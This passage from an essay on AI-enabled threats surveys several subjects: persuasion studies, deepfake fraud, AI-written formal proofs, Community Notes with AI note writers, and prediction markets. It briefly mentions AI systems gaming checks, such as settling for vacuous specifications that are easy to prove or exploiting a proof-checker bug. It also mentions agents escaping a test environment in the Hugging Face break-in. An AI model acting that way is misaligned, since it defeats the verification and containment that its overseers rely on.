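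The 21 points make it unlikely that these participants were hard to persuade, either in general or on this policy. The hidden persuasion probably had too few opportunities, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives it no opening to discuss economic policy, and a chatbot that has to escape notice cannot argue at length. In an open conversation, people focus on one subject and hear the whole case. Debates and appeals for donations also work this way, which would explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects.

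An attacker therefore has to get people into the conversation, and better arguments do not help with that. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024), OpenAI described five propaganda campaigns that had used its models and found no sign that the models had meaningfully enlarged the campaigns' audiences. The owner of a popular chatbot would already have an audience. A one-point shift across hundreds of millions of users could matter in a close vote, although the experiment measured views on a policy, not votes.

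### Impersonation and fake accounts

In early 2024, criminals used deepfakes, or AI-generated likenesses of real people, to deceive an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. The deepfakes imitated the faces and voices of the chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call. The employee sent $25.6 million to accounts the criminals controlled.

Fake voices have become hard to recognise. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai and colleagues, 2023) found that listeners identified fake speech 73 percent of the time. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners identified newer clones as fake about 60 percent of the time, and accepted a clone as the real person's voice about 80 percent of the time. The two experiments used different recordings and procedures,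 so the lower detection rate is only rough evidence that voice cloning has improved.

The best official figures on losses come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its annual report for 2025 counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million. That was about 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime that year. The total for all internet crime in 2023 was $12.5 billion.

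The 4 percent figure may be too low, because victims who never realise that a voice was fake will not mention AI, and many people do not report fraud at all. It may also overstate AI's contribution, since a criminal who used AI to write a message might have stolen the same money without it. The figure covers every use of AI in fraud, so losses to deepfakes alone are smaller. The FBI has no comparable figure for 2023.

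Evidence about fake accounts is weaker, because a successful one looks like a real person. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used AI accounts there for several months. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as people with invented life stories, and the researchers reported that no user had voiced suspicion that AI was writing them. This shows that such accounts can pass as human in one forum, but not how many operate elsewhere.

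The cost of creating accounts is easier to measure. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (2025) tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account past the text-message check that many platforms require. The average price was about 26 cents in the United States and almost $5 in Japan. At the American price, an attacker could verify 10,000 accounts for about $2,600, and AI can now write different messages for each account.

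### The four threats compared

| Threat | Growth in capability | Observed harm | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | From just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to complete attacks on a well-secured simulated network in December 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, espionage against about 30 organisations, and more exploited flaws | Good for capability; weak for AI's share of the harm |
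| Biology | From no significant help with written questions in 2024 to fourfold accuracy for novices; no clear gain in the laboratory with mid-2025 models | No publicly confirmed attack with material help from AI | Good for test scores; one small trial of laboratory work |
| Persuasion | From matching ordinary writers in 2023 to beating debate champions and canvassers in 2026 | No measured effect on an election; little reach in the early campaigns that OpenAI studied | Strong experiments; little evidence from real campaigns |
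| Impersonation | Voice clones that listeners take for the real person about 80% of the time; AI accounts that passed as human in one forum | $25.6 million at Arup; $893 million in AI-related US complaints for 2025 | Official but incomplete for fraud; poor for fake accounts |

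## Formal verification of software

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers as well as defenders, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the defenders eliminate the danger only when they have found every flaw. Formal verification instead rules out a whole class of flaws at once, including ones nobody has thought to look for, because a proof covers every input a program could receive. Even a more capable attacker cannot exploit flaws that have been ruled out, which is why Buterin hoped the method would hold up even against a superintelligent AI.

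Testing can show that a program has bugs but not that it has none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970. Even a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers has more possible inputs than any computer could try.

### From specification to checked proof

Formal verification starts with a specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification on every input. A small program called a checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The proof can come from a stranger or an unreliable AI, because the checker rejects it if any step is wrong. Buterin imagined personal AI assistants that check such proofs before their owners share any health data.

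Suppose the program should sort a list of numbers. A first specification might ask only for ascending order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker would rightly accept the proof. The specification omits that the output must contain the same items as the input. Adding "every number in the input appears in the output, and the reverse" excludes the empty list, but it still admits a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The condition has to be about counts. For every number v:

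count(v, out) = count(v, in)

With both conditions, the specification is right. One program that meets it inserts the numbers one at a time into their places in a sorted list. The proof starts with a lemma, an intermediate result, that inserting x into a sorted list gives a sorted list with the same contents plus one more x. An empty list is already sorted, and if the program correctly sorts every list of n numbers, the lemma shows that it also sorts every list of n + 1, so it works for lists of any length. If the insertion step threw away duplicates, the lemma would be false and no proof of it would pass the checker.

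Formal verification uses two main kinds of tool. With an interactive prover, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI writes out the proof in detail. Dafny and Verus search for most of the proof automatically, and the programmer adds hints where the search fails. Automatic search takes less work but is fragile. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that merely renaming something in the program can make a previously successful search fail.

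### What a proof cost before AI

The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers announced its proof in 2009. A kernel is the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and its main proofs are about 165,000 lines long, or 19 lines for each line of code. The team needed about two person-years to write the kernel and about 20 to verify it, including nine spent on tools and libraries.

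Changes also took a lot of work. Donaldson reports that updating the proofs took about a person-year when the team added one feature to the kernel. Three critics of the method had predicted this in 1979, arguing that real programs never stop changing and that there was no reason to expect the second proof to be easier than the first. A later study of seL4 and other large projects suggested that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long.

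### What AI has changed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested AI models on thousands of small tasks in which they received a formal specification and had to produce a program and a proof. Together, the models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The tasks differed somewhat between languages, so the gaps are only a rough guide to which language is easiest.

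In May 2026, writing proofs still looked like the main obstacle. *VeriContest* (2026) tested models on about a thousand problems from programming competitions. The best model wrote correct code for 98 percent of them and an acceptable specification for 57 percent. It wrote a proof for only 14 percent, even when given the specification and the code.

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 problems in the benchmark in about 35 hours (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). The median proof cost $1.20 and the whole run $1,792. The improvement is not all due to a better model, because the earlier figure came from single attempts in Verus, while these agents worked in Lean and had unlimited attempts within three hours. But under the benchmark's own Verus rules, Opus 5.5 still proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference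 proofs. In a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at most settings, for around 50 cents to a dollar each.

Tasks from existing verification projects are a harder test than competition problems, which are short and self-contained, because each proof depends on definitions scattered across many files. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 100 of these tasks. The agents proved 93 to 100 of them, depending on the model, and 82 to 89 under a stricter rule that rejects any proof with extra assumptions, including those inherited from the projects.

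Whole projects were harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write and verify all the code for 43 projects, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. The remaining specifications depended on facts about the project as a whole, and the agents kept working on one specification at a time instead of building shared lemmas that would have let them prove several. Newer models have appeared since August, and 90 minutes is little time for this kind of work.

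The best evidence about large programs comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), in which two MIT professors used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. This took them 102 days, including the time to build their method from scratch. If both worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, or roughly a thirty-fifth of the labour that went into seL4's proof.

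Part of the saving arose because the pair could build on an official model of the processor and a logic for concurrent programs that did not exist in 2009. They also did much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. In other respects xv6 was harder to verify. Its developers did not write it with verification in mind, and the proof covers several processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment.

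The agents' proof is also long, at about 190 lines for every line of the kernel, but nobody has to read it because the checker verifies it. When the pair changed the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, while the comparable job for seL4 had taken a person-year. The faster repair is probably more important than the lower initial cost, because few companies would verify a program if they could then no longer afford to change it.

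### The mathematical formalizations of 2026

The largest machine-checked proofs are about mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The only human mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, such as which part to finish soon. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state, and they succeeded only after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. Vero's agents might have benefited from a similar map.

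In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents worked for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project took more human effort than Anthropic's, and its page credits 31 people, including four core contributors. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published proof, which about 100 mathematicians had written over several decades.

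So a proof's size no longer makes it infeasible. But mathematicians had already stated precisely what had to be proved, which is the part software developers find hardest. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its meaning has been settled for centuries. The standard Lean library already contained the statement, so Anthropic could check by machine that its agents had proved the right one.

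### Why specifying is harder than proving

When an AI writes a proof, a checker determines whether it is valid and reports where any step fails, so the AI can easily try again. *Eureka* (2026) compares systems on a benchmark of 189 small programs. General-purpose models without this feedback proved 11 to 20 percent of the programs correct, even with 128 attempts each, while the agent systems that used it to revise their work all proved at least 84.7 percent.

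A checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but no equivalent exists for checking that the specification matches what the customer wanted. The missing condition in the sorting example is easy to spot because everyone knows what sorting means. Few people could say as precisely what a hospital's records system should do when two doctors edit the same prescription.

An AI that writes both the specification and the proof may settle for a specification that is easy to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a number that is at least zero, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass.

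They also reran an earlier system for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of its solutions to one set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs did not state what the output should be, and only 1.9 percent included a statement that referred to a separately defined specification. Dafny still confirmed weaker properties, such as that the programs would eventually stop. The earlier system required no more than that, so its acceptance rate does not measure how many programs were correct.

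Vempaty and colleagues' system always proves its programs against a separate specification, but 11 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15 percent failed on another. The most likely explanation is that the specifications did not capture what the tasks asked for.

People make these mistakes too. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in Vero, but several errors still got through. The team found these errors by letting the agents prove instead that no program could meet the specification. This method catches contradictions, but it can't catch a specification that is too weak, like the first one for sorting, because such a specification contains no contradiction.

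### Where verified software is in use

Cryptographic libraries are the clearest success of formal verification. Firefox has included verified cryptographic code since 2017 and Chrome since 2018, and in 2026 Apple published a blueprint for verifying corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its devices. Cryptography suits formal verification unusually well because the programs are small and change rarely, and the specification already exists as a mathematical formula.

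Amazon is the most prominent user of formal verification among cloud providers. In 2024 it deployed a verified version of the program that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, which runs about a billion times a second. Donaldson reports that as this program grew, automatic proof search became more fragile, until it delayed new releases. Amazon also runs automated solvers on its customers' settings, about a billion times a day for its S3 storage service alone, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. These checks protect customers from exposing their files by mistake, but they do not prove that the storage software is correct.

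Among operating systems, seL4 has had the most demanding public trial. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme from 2012 to 2017 that put the kernel on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who started with control of one part of the onboard computer could not reach the flight controls. Another DARPA programme, PROVERS, began in 2024 and aims to make verification usable by non-specialist engineers.

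Formal verification on Ethereum began with single programs. Before the network changed how it reaches consensus, the company Runtime Verification verified the deposit contract, which went live in 2020 to hold participants' funds. Since 2024 the Ethereum Foundation has also funded the verification of zkEVMs, programs that use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a batch of transactions was processed correctly. A flaw in a zkEVM could let someone create money with a proof that looks valid. On Solana, another blockchain, Serbanuta and colleagues have applied their own verifier to working code since June 2026.

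The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made the most direct attempt to use AI in May 2026, when it invited proposals for security-critical components that are ready for real use and have machine-checked proofs. Its principle was that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Donaldson helps to run Keystone, one of the funded projects, which will try to verify the software that serves language models to users. A failure in that software could let one customer see another's queries.

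Nobody knows what share of the world's critical software is verified, because there is no register and no agreed definition of "critical". Bursuc and colleagues say only that verified software is a tiny fraction of all software. Measured in lines of code, the fraction is surely well under 1 percent, since the Linux kernel alone has around 40 million lines, more than 4,000 times as many as seL4 had. But counting lines understates the coverage of the most heavily used components, because a few thousand verified lines in a browser can protect connections for hundreds of millions of people.

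### What can still go wrong

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. The theorem about xv6 guarantees that the kernel will never produce a wrong output, but not that it will produce any output. It also doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's secrets. Kaashoek and Zeldovich state both limits, but a buyer who heard only that the kernel was "verified" would probably assume that it always produced an output and kept each program's secrets from the others.

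Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Every proof about a running program depends on a description of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official description of their processor because they could not complete their proof. The error could bring back a memory mapping that the kernel had just deleted. They also discovered that xv6 would have failed on hardware that follows the processor's specification. It had worked only because its developers had always tested it on an emulator that departs from that specification.

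Some attacks need no mistake in the software because they exploit physical effects that such descriptions leave out. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, extracts secrets by measuring traces left when the processor runs instructions it predicts will be needed. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells.

Proofs about cryptographic code have a similar gap. They usually show that the code computes the right formula, but they assume that the formula is secure, which mathematicians have not proved. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect a verified library, users will have to replace the library even though its proof remains valid.

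The checker can itself have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that made a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem appear correct. The bug was in a faster route that runs compiled code, and Lean's logical core was sound. A standard command for listing a proof's assumptions showed that the proof had used this route. Lean's developers fixed the worst part of the bug within about three hours. Serbanuta and colleagues and Anthropic accepted only proofs that avoid the compiled route, but someone who looks only for the tick on the screen could be fooled. An AI under pressure to produce proofs might find such a bug before anyone else.

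Many attacks do not need a software flaw. The attacker in GAO's example got in with stolen passwords, and Arup's employee sent the money voluntarily. Verification could help against break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw, but only if someone has verified the affected component against the right specification.

### Whether verification will become routine

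Bursuc and colleagues imagine verification as an automatic last step in compiling a program, with people writing only the specifications. Donaldson worked mainly on verification for twelve years, then put most of his effort into automated testing because proofs rarely scaled to the programs people use. He thinks the AI models of late 2025 changed this, though he is less sure that AI will help with fully automatic verification methods, whose limits are mathematical.

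Optimists reasonably argue that the difficulty of getting specifications right can be reduced. Many useful specifications, such as "never reads memory that belongs to another program", are the same for every program, so an expert can write them once. Before attempting a proof, developers can test others by checking that they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Serbanuta and colleagues tested 658 of the specifications they had translated, reviewed many of the rest, and found none that were wrong. But they started from specifications that experts had already reviewed and had test cases to compare them with, while a company with an old payroll system may have neither.

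The cost of proofs should also suit efforts to strengthen defence without creating new concentrations of power. *Eureka* reached its score with an open-weight model, so small organisations do not have to depend on a few AI companies to verify their own code.

Existing software is harder to verify. At xv6's ratio of proof to program, verifying Linux would take more than seven billion lines of proof, and someone would first have to specify what its 40 million lines of code are supposed to do. The usual reply is that this is unnecessary because a small verified core can confine everything else, as it did on the helicopter. The theorem about xv6 holds even while the kernel runs an unknown program in its sandbox, a restricted space for untrusted software. Confinement limits how far an intruder can get, but it does not protect what is inside the same compartment. An attacker who hacks a browser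 on a verified kernel may be unable to reach the rest of the computer but may still be able to empty a bank account open in another tab.

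## Community Notes and crowd-sourced fact-checking

Community Notes relies on volunteers to judge whether a post, such as one about an election, is misleading, because no machine can settle that question the way a proof checker can settle whether a program meets its specification. The volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, and rate one another's notes. Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch and began showing notes to the public in October 2022.

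### How the bridging algorithm works

To find notes that people on both sides approve of, the bridging algorithm separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one camp. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n as:

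rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint axis. If both positions are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the expected rating goes up. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the recorded ratings, and X does not ask raters about their politics. Raters who approve of the same notes end up close together on the axis.

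X displays a note once i_n reaches 0.40, the same threshold given in *Birdwatch* (2022), the original description of the algorithm. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), this threshold was still in use in November 2026. By then, X was recalculating the scores every hour from a record of about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

Suppose that 90 raters sit at +1 on the axis and 10 at −1, that all are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and that the constant is 0.2. Everyone in the larger camp rates note A helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it unhelpful. Note B gets a "helpful" from 80 percent of each camp and a "not helpful" from the rest. In a simple vote, A would beat B by 90 to 80. The algorithm has to match the average rating in each camp:

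Note A: 0.2 + i + f = 1 and 0.2 + i − f = 0, so i = 0.3 and f = 0.5

Note B: 0.2 + i + f = 0.8 and 0.2 + i − f = 0.8, so i = 0.6 and f = 0

Note A stays hidden and X displays note B. Recruiting 900 more supporters at +1 would not help note A, because both of its equations would stay the same.

This leaves out a penalty that pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that the penalty is equivalent to starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, so a note with k real ratings scores roughly i × k/(k + 9). With ten ratings, Note B would score 0.32 instead of 0.6, and it would need eighteen to reach 0.40. A good note on an obscure post may therefore never get enough ratings to appear.

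### What a note does to a post

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how notes affect a post's spread. The study followed 40,078 posts on which someone had proposed a note. It compared each post that received a visible note with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other posts that had spread similarly before the note appeared. After the note appeared, posts got 46.1 percent fewer reposts than their controls. Likes fell by about as much, but views fell far less.

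Notes reduced reposts by only 11.6 percent over a post's whole life, because they arrive late. Judging from the two figures, about three quarters of the reposts happen before the note appears.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, cites a study by Chuai and others. In that study, notes roughly doubled the odds of deletion and cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. University of Rochester researchers compared posts that had public notes with posts whose notes only contributors could see, and found that authors were 32 percent more likely to delete posts with public notes. If authors delete posts to protect their reputations, notes will have less effect on accounts created to spread falsehoods.

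*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that the launch of Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that notes appeared too slowly to affect the early stage, when posts spread most. This is compatible with the result from Slaughter and colleagues, because a note can nearly halve a post's later spread while total spread barely changes if few posts get notes and most of those get them late.

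*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people whose posts had received a visible note with people whose posts had only a proposed one. Those who received visible notes did not go on to post detectably fewer misleading claims.

All these studies count what people do on X, which is only a proxy for what they believe. The evidence on belief comes from smaller experiments. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one in which people who saw notes were better at recognising misleading posts, whatever their politics, and trusted the notes more than bare warning labels. The notes also seem reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a review of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of the notes entirely accurate.

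### How many misleading posts get a note

Community Notes on X had about 133,000 contributors in November 2023. By March 2026 about 1.4 million people had enrolled, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Far fewer take part regularly. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4 percent in 2025, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8 percent. Human contributors wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026.

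Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million that people had written by January 2025, Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9 percent were on display, raters had rejected 4.0 percent, and the other 88.1 percent were waiting for more ratings. The R Street Institute points out that some of the waiting notes have too few raters, while others have dozens but get nearly all their support from one side.

Adding more raters would do little for a note that only one side supports. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had contained none for the conservative challenger. One post got 4.6 million views. DiResta reported in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote corrections, but none reached consensus. The vote count was public record, but the algorithm can measure only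 whether raters agree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied 13 countries in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* and concluded that such failures result from the system's design.

Indicator found notes on 20.5 percent of the X posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, which gives a rough measure of coverage. If the same share of all false posts get notes, and each note cuts a post's total reposts by 11.6 percent, then notes reduce reposts of false posts by about 2.4 percent overall. The real figure could be higher, since some authors delete their posts and notes probably go to the posts with the most readers. It could be lower, because AFP checks prominent claims, which contributors are more likely to notice.

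Notes take longest to appear when events move fast. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. In its sample of popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10 percent got a visible note, after 46 hours on average. X has been working on alerts for people who liked, reposted or replied to a post before its note appeared (Mehrotra, 2026, *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*). These alerts could reach some of the people a late note misses, but not those who only read the post.

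### Notes written by AI

X has tried to speed up note writing by opening it to AI. The first AI writer joined in September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one, and X supplies these writers with lists of posts for which users have requested a note or publicly asked X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

Miller and colleagues describe the entrance test, which covers the writer's 50 latest trial notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass an abuse classifier. A second model estimates whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. Writers that pass get a daily allowance based on their hit rate, which is the share of their notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 submitted notes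 for rating.

AI-written notes are labelled on the rating form and go through the same ratings and algorithm as other notes, so volunteers still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. Under that proposal, people would also keep writing notes, particularly on breaking news, on niche subjects, and where a correction depends on how readers will interpret a post. Since February 2026, people and AI have also worked on notes together through Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this process.

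The R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI-written notes and 8.9 percent of human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. Among notes that got a verdict, raters found 88.8 percent of the AI notes and 68.5 percent of the human ones helpful. When raters disliked an AI note, their most common reason was that the post did not need one, and some notes corrected jokes.

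A field test by Li and Bakker, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), seems to contradict this, since X displayed 13 percent of their AI writer's notes and 18 percent of the human notes. But the average helpfulness scores were almost identical, and raters rejected fewer of the AI notes. The AI writer tended to reach posts later, so its notes collected fewer ratings. The share of notes that X displays therefore depends on timing and the choice of posts as well as on quality. The choice of posts probably makes AI look better in the R Street figures, because about 18 percent of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and AI writers cannot submit such notes.

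AI has increased the supply of notes more than it has shortened the wait for a verdict. In the R Street data, the median time from writing a note to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes, about the same as the 6.3 hours for human ones, because the same volunteers rate both. But AI can write notes sooner. X's own AI, the Community Writer, submitted the first note on 60 percent of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. It also withdraws notes that early ratings suggest will fail, which leaves raters more time for the others. By September 2026, X was displaying 86 percent more notes a day than a year earlier.

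In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52 percent of the notes X displayed. A month earlier, Indicator had found that eight AI contributors were writing half of the visible notes, and DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, later reported that X runs the six dominant ones. X's control over these contributors is at odds with d/acc's aim of decentralizing such power. X has published the Community Writer's code, and raters can vote down any note it proposes. But they cannot vote on a note it never writes, so a company could in principle avoid writing notes on certain people's posts. Human contributors remain a partial safeguard. In June, 30 percent of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, but 42 percent had notes only from AI.

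### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and adopt a version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. About 200,000 people had signed up by the time testing began in March, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). Heise reported in *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications* that by September 2025 about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6 percent of them. A year later Meta counted 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July 2026.

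The comparison with the old programme depends on what is counted. Meta says it now adds notes to twice as many US posts a day as it once labelled with fact-checks. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), written by the coordinator of a network of European fact-checkers, compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Meta's software copies a label onto every post that repeats a debunked claim. Notes can also be copied, but only to near-identical posts in the same app and only if contributors agree.

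Indicator's comparison is more informative because it uses claims that professional fact-checkers had already found false. Only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked carried a note, about a seventh of the rate on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer and needed time.

Contributors also choose different subjects than professional fact-checkers would. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes published in the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context, but some corrected elected officials, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. A "false" rating used to reduce how many people saw a post, while a note doesn't affect its reach.

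TikTok launched its version, Footnotes, in the United States in July 2025 with almost 80,000 contributors, while keeping its professional fact-checkers. YouTube began a smaller US test in June 2024 with invited contributors. Nearly all the research is about X because X publishes its code, notes and ratings.

Outside the United States, Meta still pays for fact-checking. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that the company began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026 without showing them to the public, and that fact-checking there is unchanged for now, though Meta hopes notes will eventually replace it. In its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes and fact-checking as interchangeable. It warned that notes could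 contribute to real harm in places with political violence or large disinformation networks.

It also observed that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. The R Street Institute found that Reuters, Snopes and AFP's fact-checking service were among the sources AI writers cite most. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore weaken the notes that replace them.

### Coordinated manipulation

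A bridging algorithm makes it harder for like-minded accounts to influence which notes appear, but coordination can still work. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its politicians, according to Indicator. They rated 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful, and an unusually large share of the notes on 84 posts disappeared. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were correct.

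Hiding a note is easier than publishing one, because a note needs support from both sides to be published. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington simulated such a system and concluded that dishonest raters could suppress notes of their choice if they made up 5 to 20 percent of all raters. In practice, a small group may have disproportionate influence. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of all ratings between 2021 and 2025.

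Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite manipulation, in which accounts pretend to disagree and then jointly support a bad note. Using X's historical data, they found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7 percent of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. That figure applies only to the core equation. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds back newly successful notes while it collects more ratings. It has since added further safeguards against such false consensus. Four of the paper's seven authors work for X.

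X releases its ratings after 48 hours, which helps outsiders discover campaigns like the British one but also lets manipulators study the system. Meta shares much less and relies more on checking who takes part. Its contributors need an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and their ratings count only after they have submitted ten. A patient attacker with many accounts could meet these conditions, so the algorithm's protection depends partly on proof of personhood.

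### Persuasion in private conversations

Community Notes offers almost no protection against an AI that persuades people one at a time, although open conversations of that kind produced the largest changes of opinion in experiments. Meta's *Community Notes* page excludes private posts and messages. Including them would achieve little and would require raters to read strangers' messages. The algorithm needs about ten people with different views to rate a note on the same text, but a private conversation has one reader, and the AI gives the next person a different argument.

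Notes are badly suited to countering persuasion spread across many small messages, even when those messages are public. University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on Reddit that told invented life stories, which no link could refute. On X, the largest list of posts that AI note writers receive covers only 8.1 percent of daily views and is weighted towards widely seen posts. More than half of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer than ten ratings.

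Notes can help indirectly when a chatbot repeats a false claim that is also circulating in public. An assistant on the user's own device, of the kind Buterin wants, could look up existing notes during a conversation and point out the errors. It would find no notes on a new claim, and it would help little against a misleading argument made entirely of true statements.

AI companies could also apply bridging when they train chatbots. They could ask people with opposing views to rate a chatbot's answers to common political questions, then train it to give answers that both sides find fair. But this depends on the company's cooperation, and it would not restrain an owner who wanted the chatbot to persuade people.

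## Prediction markets as public information

Unlike volunteers who rate Community Notes, traders in a prediction market risk money on each judgement, and anyone can see the resulting price for free. Buterin calls the deliberate use of such markets to inform readers "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his description of it as starting with a fact people want to know, then designing a market to get it from traders.

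### How trading produces a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a prime minister resigns by the end of June and nothing otherwise, and that it costs 40 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of resignation is 55 percent expects to make 15 cents on each contract:

0.55 × $1 − $0.40 = $0.15

If a contract pays $1 when the prime minister leaves office, a trader who thinks it is underpriced can buy it, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is only 30 percent can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the prime minister stays. Trading slows when nobody sees enough profit to continue. If the price of the first contract is then 48 cents, readers can take 48 percent as the traders' combined estimate of the chance that the prime minister leaves.

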